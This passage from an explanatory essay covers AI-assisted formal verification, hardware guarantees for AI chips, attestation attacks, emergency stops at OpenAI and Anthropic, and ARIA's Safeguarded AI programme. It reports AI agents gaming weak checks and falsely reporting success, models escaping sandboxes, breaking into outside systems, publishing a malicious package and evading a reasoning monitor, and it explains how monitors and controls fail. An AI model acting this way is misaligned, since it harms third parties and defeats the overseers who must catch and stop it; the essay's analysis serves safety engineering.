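| System calls always finish | Proved | Not proved |
| Programs cannot leak data to each other | Proved later | Not proved |

If both researchers worked every day, 102 days comes to about 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for the seL4-specific part of the 2009 proof. The comparison is rough because the projects proved different things, but the xv6 proof covers several of the assumptions on which seL4 still depends. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the main abstractions and specifications themselves, and they gave the agents prompts that added up to about three times the length of their paper.

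The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors. That model is part of the trusted base, so even a standard hardware model needs scrutiny. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because programmers can make a proof easier by planning for it. The developers of xv6 had not planned for a proof, and the researchers changed little beyond fixing the bugs.

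Other projects report similar savings. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the part of the smart-contract language Move that checks how programs share data. The work produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI (Lean, 2026). Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure web connections. The automatic prover settled 49,280 proof obligations, and human supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than in comparable verification by hand.

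For most of that software, Philipp's agents proved only that it would run without errors such as an overflow. An encryption routine that returned the message unchanged could pass that check. Some defects were found only through tests with known answers, trials with other software or human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agents tried to get around them and reported success.

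Anthropic has worked on a larger scale with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to make it crash, and proved that no input within a set limit could do so, though a library could still give a wrong answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

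For safeguards around AI, the largest benefit may be that changes would take less human work. If Philipp's ratio applied to seL4, the feature that took a person-year to re-verify would take one to three weeks of supervision. Engineers could then update a verified gate as often as the agent's tools change. They could also verify parts that now rely on testing, such as Tether's translation of system calls into actions.

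Proving all of Linux would be much harder. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, and at that rate ten million lines of code would need 2.4 billion lines of proof. De Moura says that Lean's current method of rechecking proofs with separate checkers does not scale to a billion lines.

The HACMS layout, in which a small verified system confines a large unverified one, therefore still makes sense. If an agent needs many cores and accelerators, the gate could run on a separate small computer with a verified kernel. The agent's accelerators then could not overwrite the gate's memory, and its programs could not disturb the gate's memory cells.

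## Chips and enclosures that enforce rules and report what they run

A verified kernel protects a gate only if the machine is running that kernel, on a chip that nobody has altered. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware that enforces such conditions itself. This "provably compliant hardware" checks every action against a formal specification before carrying it out. A compliant GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

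Such a chip could use its own clock to enforce an expiry date on a program, a hardware version of the expiring approvals that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. It could check its location with a built-in GPS receiver and refuse to work outside permitted places. It could also need a steady supply of digital tokens to run, so that their issuer could slow or stop an AI system by withholding them. A chip that steers a car would need a backup in place before its tokens ran out. If somebody tampered with the chip, it would erase its cryptographic keys.

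Tegmark and Omohundro overstate the protection when they write that breaking the rules would be "provably physically impossible", because Dickson's objection to proofs about models applies to chips too. For example, a transmitter placed next to the GPS receiver could imitate the satellites and give it a false position, even if the chip's logic were flawless. Tegmark and Omohundro list two related tasks among the unsolved problems: proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and limiting the difference between a device and its description.

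### A guarantee processor on the data path

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, 2025) turned the idea into an engineering proposal, known as flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned it. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor that monitors what goes in and out of the chip and signs statements about it, such as that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing. The owner could prove this to a regulator or a rival country without revealing anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden computations.

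The chip could only enforce rules about the computation itself. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could not detect whether a user searching for flaws in a computer system intends to repair or exploit them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting the guarantee processor on the chip's main data path, where they call it an interlock. Data would have to pass through the interlock, so it would not have to rely on the chip's own account of what it had received or sent. An interlock closer to the chip sees more but has more data to handle. Their rough figures for NVIDIA's H100 chip show how much computing it would take to encrypt the traffic at each point:

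| Connection | Data per second | Encryption cost, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| Chip to nearby chips | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| Chip to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

They consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to start, because outsiders could replace it without redesigning the chip. However, an interlock there would not directly monitor traffic between a chip and its neighbours in the same server.

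### Counting the computing behind a model

Regulators use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. A developer could hide a large training run by dividing it into parts and calling them unrelated. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock therefore keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each. It sends this list with any data, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher count for each chip.

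A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A list that records each chip's operations separately avoids this, and a list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

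A developer might also disguise the results of one training run as ordinary data for the next. The interlock could require an auditor to vouch for incoming data, or it could delay unexplained data. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would take at least 30 months.

The guarantee processor must also check that the chip performed the operations it reported, which it could do by repeating a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor about 1/192 as powerful as an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. If it repeated one operation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would escape detection with probability (191/192)^1,000, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the developer cannot predict which operations will be checked and that the processor reads the chip's true memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated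 attacker might be able to fake what the processor reads.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

None of this works if the owner can open the case and disconnect the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of having been opened, which is enough if inspectors can visit and the misuse does not have to be prevented immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering and automatically erases the keys or permanently disables the chip, for example with a surge of voltage. Its sensors might measure the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the walls, which changes when somebody cuts through it.

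Erasing keys protects secrets but may not prevent further use of the chip. An owner who obtained a working copy of the chip's basic software elsewhere might get the chip running again without the guarantee processor. Enforcing rules about future use therefore requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can remove the safeguard.

A third type derives a secret key from physical properties of the enclosure, so that breaking in destroys the key. It needs no battery, but regenerating the key can take seconds. Active sensors respond in milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two.

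AI chips make all of these designs harder because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. A larger enclosure around many chips is quicker to design, but a successful break-in exposes more chips, and repairing any one of them may require opening the enclosure.

False alarms are also expensive if the response is permanent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, sensors that wrongly triggered once per chip every 1,000 years would destroy about 100 working chips a year. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an attacker could deliberately trigger such a response to disable hardware.

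### Who can change the rules

AI changes quickly, so the guarantee processor has to accept new rules, but only from authorized parties. Petrie and Aarne propose that an update take effect only if at least k of n named parties, which could be companies, regulators or countries, have signed it. Major changes could need more signatures than minor ones.

If a rule needs signatures from k of n parties, any k of them can impose one and any n − k + 1 can block one. For example, if five countries share control and four must sign, no three can impose a restriction, but any two can block an urgent security fix. If only three had to sign, it would take three countries to block a fix, but three would also be enough to impose an abusive restriction.

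An owner could decline to install an unwelcome update. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips stop working unless they receive an update regularly, perhaps every three months. A shorter interval brings new rules into force sooner but makes every chip more dependent on the signers. If the signers could not agree on an update before the deadline, all the chips could stop at once. One possible remedy is to have the chips revert to a restricted set of basic functions.

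### Prototypes, costs and delays

Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside team could develop a working version for leading AI chips for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts total about 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

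The hardware need not take up much of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another of Petrie's designs, which would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Each block could disable part of the chip if it lacked a valid licence. Because the blocks are spread out, an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them all.

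Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They also estimated that a version built into the chips would displace older hardware from the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Network cards or other added parts could be ready sooner. An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which gives some evidence about the chip's workload, but the prototype cannot control that workload. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip counting of operations as a technology that needed research and had no working prototype.

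Several narrower projects are under way. *Secure Edge* (US Department of Defense, 2025) describes a prototype by a team under Northrop Grumman that combines NVIDIA GPUs with a separate security component, which must determine that the environment is safe before the GPU handles critical information. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company is building protection against physical attacks into the back of its silicon. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to particular hardware. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips.

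### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering one of the simplest of these functions, checking where a chip is. Smugglers have been evading US limits on chip exports on a large scale, according to *Tracking AI Chips* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Timing a signal is harder to fool than GPS. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

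300 × t / 2 = 150t kilometres away

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark computer that contacted it. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by extracting its signing key and having another computer near the landmark answer in its place. Location checks therefore depend on how well the key is protected.

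The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to detect whether exported AI chips had been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including signal timing and periodic inspection. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could move chips before a scheduled visit.

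The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. The location checks were then still a proposal.

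### How attestation works

Attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what software it is running, relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private root key that is supposed never to leave it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the private key can produce them.
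2. As the machine starts, each program takes a hash of the next one before running it. This is called measured boot. A protected register holds a value m, and for each new program c the chip replaces m with H(m, H(c)), where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and the order in which they started.
3. The person checking the machine, or their software, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains m, the random number and a public key for the current connection. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. The connection key stops the operator from getting a report from an honest machine and then sending the data to a different one.
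4. The checker verifies the certificate and the signature, then looks for m in a public log of approved software. Operators can add entries to the log but cannot secretly change or remove them, so they cannot give one customer a special version without leaving a record.

Even then, m only identifies a file. To know what the file does, people need its source code and a reproducible build, one in which anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. An auditor can then connect the code they have read, or a proof about it, to the machine that is running it. This mostly answers Dickson's question about how anyone would know that a machine is the one in the proof.

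Attestation does not show that the software is safe. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program after it has started, the measurement m stays the same.

### Apple's and NVIDIA's versions

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple says the phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple publishes this software for researchers to inspect, but has released source code for only some components. Researchers can therefore confirm which files the servers should be running, but they have to work out what much of the software does from compiled code. Apple also designs the chips, issues their certificates and operates the servers, so users still have to trust Apple before they can rely on any of these protections.

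NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to protect customers who run AI on somebody else's machines. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps the machine's operator from seeing what it computes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

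The protected area is on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, and the GPU connects to it over an encrypted link. Petrie and Aarne describe how companies such as EQTY Lab use attestation keys from both chips to sign a record of the software and data used to train a model. An auditor with the full logs can then check how the developer trained it. But this does not stop the developer from training another model on the same chips without keeping a record.

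According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's version worked on only one server at a time as of April 2025, and NVIDIA did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on these protected areas that requires physical access to the server. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Two related attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works on the latest Intel and AMD systems, according to SecurityWeek.

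Researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can sign a report that describes approved software while running something else. Because the signature is genuine, someone checking the report remotely can't detect the deception.

The attack also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into the GPU. NVIDIA's system relies on the main processor, so once the researchers had that processor's key, they could run AI workloads without the protection and still pass the check. This is a common-cause failure, because one stolen key defeats what appear to be separate checks by two companies' chips.

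Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Both companies exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. That may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and staff, but it doesn't help a regulator who is relying on the report because the owner might cheat.

### Hardware in the hands of a hostile owner

Better enclosures would make such attacks considerably harder. In April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But they are specialised security devices rather than AI chips, which run hot, and researchers have broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne conclude that national governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures. If an owner has a government's skill and money,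 no chip now on the market can be relied on to enforce rules or report accurately against that owner's wishes.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, with inspections like those for nuclear material. Such inspections would probably catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and has altered 1% of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random and can always recognise an altered chip, they will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Secretly training a leading model would risk detection because it takes thousands of chips.

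An attacker needs to open only one machine to steal a key, and the same inspection would have just a 0.3% chance of picking that machine. Many checkers accept a report from any genuine chip, so the attacker could use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. A register of chips would limit the damage by letting the checker compare reports against where each chip should be and how much work one chip can do. A key used to sign for a thousand machines would then stand out.

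Sometimes the adversary is the AI agent rather than the hardware's owner. A laboratory that wants to confine its own agent controls the building, and the agent cannot attach equipment to a server unless it persuades somebody to help. Physical attacks therefore matter much less than flaws that software can exploit. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws of this kind in trusted execution environments too. Proofs about the software would reduce this risk, which better enclosures would do little to address.

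### Who controls the controls

If the hardware could enforce rules even against its owners, whoever set those rules would have a great deal of power. An issuer of Tegmark and Omohundro's tokens could shut down every AI system that depended on them. They also warn that giving small groups too much power makes their members targets for bribery, blackmail and manipulation by AI. That risk would apply to token issuers. They propose another layer of hardware-enforced rules, which could require a vote before anyone changed the others.

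Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". One of their replies is that the hardware can be limited to verification. It would produce evidence that owners could choose to share but could not stop anything, so it would give governments no new means of coercion. This is only partly convincing, because a government could make the evidence a condition of operating a data centre, and cheap, reliable evidence would make a strict law easier to enforce.

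For hardware that enforces rules, flexHEG's proponents propose requiring several major countries to approve each change. This would make it hard for one government to use the system against its rivals. It would give less protection to countries without a vote, or to citizens if the governments in control all wanted the same restriction. The proponents also argue that if countries came to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons, they would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and flexHEG would make that oversight more private and more widely shared.

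*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a further protection, a minimum amount of computing that chips would always allow, regardless of the rules. This would limit what even a united group of governments could do. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if the permanent part of the software had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation. The minimum is also hard to set, because a high one would leave room for dangerous AI and a low one would protect almost nobody.

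Dalrymple's original idea also included built-in limits on future rules, such as a ban on making chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably not feasible for early versions. Enforcing these limits would require a precise definition of a forbidden rule and nearly perfect software, and the people in charge would have to agree to limit their own power.

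## Emergency stops for frontier models at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can stop running it without needing a special chip. But someone must first notice that something is wrong, and a person or program must have the authority to act. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then changed how they detect and stop such behaviour in their most capable models, known as frontier models.

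### How long the incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests that same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. The search missed some records, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

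| Date in 2026 | What went wrong | When the company noticed |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | August, six to eight months later |
| From April | Three other Claude models broke into outside systems in three separate incidents | Late July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest |
| July | OpenAI's models left an isolated test and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, a day after an internal service failed |
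| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training | Within 15 minutes |

Anthropic was slow to notice because it generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had ended. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins either. According to a September assessment by Anthropic, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that took an hour to raise an alarm could have stopped most of that work.

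After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

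### OpenAI's pauses and its central stop

OpenAI's first response to the July incident was to stop running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

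In the same announcement, OpenAI set out who should stop a job and when. Detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the activity stops if the teams are still unsure. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered.

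日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in the September incident, a person began to review the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. The August rules gave staff half an hour to clear a critical alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

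On 9 November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a decision to stop a job. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs across the company. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system, which can pause a job itself if the risk is high enough, sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. This works even if the researcher who wrote the job did not include a way to stop it.

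The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from frontier research jobs until the service is restored. By contrast, Auto GCAS, the F-16's collision avoidance system, stays inactive when one of its parts fails. OpenAI can use the stricter rule because a halted training run harms nobody, although it wastes expensive computing time.

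### How much a fleet of agents can do before it stops

The 35 seconds begin when somebody or something orders the stop. The full delay is the time to detect the problem (D), the time to decide what to do (H) and the time to carry out the stop (S). If N agents each act once every s seconds, then between the first bad action and the halt they take about

N × (D + H + S) / s actions

Suppose that each agent acts every two seconds. In 35 seconds, one agent takes about 17 actions and 1,200 agents take about 21,000. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, would take 175,000 at that rate. Longer delays have much larger effects:

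| Delay | Length | One agent | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room's stop alone | 35 seconds | 17 | 21,000 |
| Detection in 15 minutes, then an automatic stop | 15 minutes 35 seconds | 467 | 561,000 |
| Both of the August time limits used in full, then a stop | 1 hour 35 seconds | 1,817 | 2.2 million |
| The 2.5 hours in September | 2.5 hours | 4,500 | 5.4 million |

The two-second interval is only an illustration, and an agent that thinks for a minute between actions would take at most one action in 35 seconds. Whatever the interval, 35 seconds is about 0.4% of 2.5 hours, so making Control Room instantaneous would have made little difference in September. Faster detection and decisions would have helped much more.

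OpenAI has since automated the decision to stop a job in this kind of event. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, the company now monitors all frontier model output in research. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages the security staff and stops the job without waiting for them. If detection were as fast as in September, the agents would have about 16 minutes instead of 2.5 hours.

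### What has to be blocked beforehand

An emergency stop protects well against harm that builds up slowly or can be undone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, when staff noticed that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version.

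Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done to other people's computers. In the most worrying of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Stopping the model a second after publication would not have withdrawn the package, which was removed by the security systems of the public registry that hosted it. Passwords and keys that an agent has stolen also remain usable until their owners learn of the theft and change them. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach one of them.

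Control Room stops the model from producing more output, but that alone does not end a program the agent has already started, recall a message or cancel a payment. After a halt, staff therefore need to find any programs still running, revoke the agent's credentials, work out what it changed, and warn anyone affected.

A designer can sort actions by asking whether the laboratory could accept 17 of them from one agent, or 21,000 from a fleet. Writing temporary files inside a sandbox passes this test. Sending data to outsiders, publishing software, logging in to somebody else's system, moving money and deleting records that have no backup all fail it, because even one may be too many. Changing the monitor or Control Room also fails, because it would disable the stop itself. Copying the model's weights to another computer fails for the same reason, since OpenAI cannot block the actions of a copy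 running elsewhere.

These actions need a gate, but even a good gate that missed only one harmful action in 1,000 would let about 21 through if all 21,000 were harmful. Removing the agents' connection to the outside world blocks most of the listed actions without anyone having to judge whether each one looks suspicious. This is the best argument for OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access, and for Anthropic's decision to cut web access in internal evaluations.

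OpenAI uses three layers of isolation: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found some, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These results are a reason to keep the monitoring and the emergency stop even when a model is supposed to be offline.

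Isolation also ends when employees start using the model. OpenAI separates research, employee use and public release into stages, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves to the next stage. The versions employees use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. These versions are also harder to stop, because an agent may be halfway through changing a live system. Control Room covers research jobs, and OpenAI says its public services have separate arrangements for shutting down a model.

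### Anthropic's automatic block

Anthropic briefly paused its cybersecurity tests, and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, while it built a real-time classifier. If the classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly connected to the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The software can therefore stop the model without waiting for the person, who investigates afterwards. If the classifier detects the first bad action, the agent completes none of the 17 actions.

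The protection depends on that recognition. Anthropic replayed its incidents and found that the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because Anthropic built the monitors in response to these ones. A different monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that conclusion. This is a common-cause failure, because the same bad reasoning defeated both the model's own caution and the monitor.

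People can also let a problem through after a monitor has detected it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

All four break-ins happened in environments built by an outside testing company, so Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before each test. A monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

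### What outsiders have been able to check

Outsiders have mostly examined past incidents. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, each published a report on OpenAI's July break-in. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets staff share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

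Such access is valuable because a company's first account can be wrong. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real.

The figures for the stopping systems, including the 35 seconds and the 15-minute detection, still come from the companies that built them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and calls for independent verification.

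A safety case would give outsiders a specific argument to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal, and says they are unlikely to be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power any time soon, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

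Both companies' monitors are classifiers and language models that flag behaviour that looks wrong. Neither company's system is based on a formal world model, and nobody has proved a limit on how often the monitors miss something. These systems have no proved bound d for the risk formula at the start, so safety depends entirely on noticing and stopping harm in time.

Even so, some of the assumptions are simple enough to state exactly and check without understanding the AI. One is "This test has no internet access," which a single outside connection would disprove. Anthropic told Claude this in its prompts, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner discovered that it was false until July.

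## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and its critics

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, set out in 2024 to build a formal world model and a proved limit on harm, both of which the laboratories' stopping systems lack. It aimed to demonstrate their value on a system such as an electricity grid. By May 2026 ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and the planned physical demonstrations, and had turned to proofs about software.

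### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a gatekeeper as an AI, built for one application, that predicts the real-world effects of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Frontier models would do much of the work of building the gatekeeper. One adapted model would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, another would search for proofs, and a third, trained to be easier to verify, would become the controller.

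People and simple software would check what these models produced. Teams of experts would audit the world model, so it would have to be written in a language that people can read and a computer can reason about. The proofs would come as certificates, which are answers with enough working for a very simple program to check. A typical certificate would show that if condition A holds now, the probability of outcome B at a later time lies within a stated range. The world model and the specification would remain in the trusted base.

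The controller would have two policies. The main one performs well in typical situations and has a safety guarantee for a limited time ahead. The backup takes over when the verifier can no longer confirm that the main one is safe. It performs less well but has a stronger guarantee that covers a wider variety of situations. This is a Simplex design, and Dalrymple cites the black-box version as one way to build it. A monitor would also track the sensor readings and estimates that the proof depends on.

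The standard of proof was looser than the word "guarantee" suggests. Under a revision of the thesis, developers could also use estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing power, provided they searched for worst cases too. That is level 7 on the 2024 paper's scale, one level below where strong guarantees start.

### Balancing a grid

Dalrymple's list of applications included deciding from moment to moment which power stations and batteries should supply a grid. An example with invented numbers shows what each part would do.

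The world model starts with the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. For a shortfall of P gigawatts, it falls at a rate of

50P / (2K) hertz per second

where 50 is the normal frequency and K is the energy stored in the rotation of the grid's generators, in gigawatt-seconds. Suppose the largest single source supplies 1.8 gigawatts, and batteries replace all of it two seconds after it fails. By then the frequency has dropped by 50 × 1.8 × 2 / (2K), or 90/K hertz. The model also puts the chance of a larger loss at below one in a million per hour.

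The specification allows a one-in-a-million chance per hour that the frequency falls below 48.8 hertz, where the grid starts to cut off customers. The main controller, a neural network, searches for the cheapest mix of sources that keeps the frequency at 49.8 hertz or above. The certificate therefore has to show that a sudden loss lowers the frequency by no more than 1 hertz, which holds if K is at least 90.

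So the monitor has to track K, among other quantities. K falls when solar panels displace spinning generators. At a K of 80, the loss of the largest source would take the frequency to about 48.7 hertz, and customers would lose power. The monitor has to switch to the backup before K reaches 90, because starting other power stations takes time. If K can fall by 2 a minute and the backup needs ten minutes to prepare, the monitor has to switch at 110.

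The backup could be a simple rule that turns the largest source down to 1.2 gigawatts and makes up the difference elsewhere. The drop is then 60/K hertz, so the grid is safe down to a K of 60. Running the grid this way costs more, but the backup covers situations that the main controller's proof does not.

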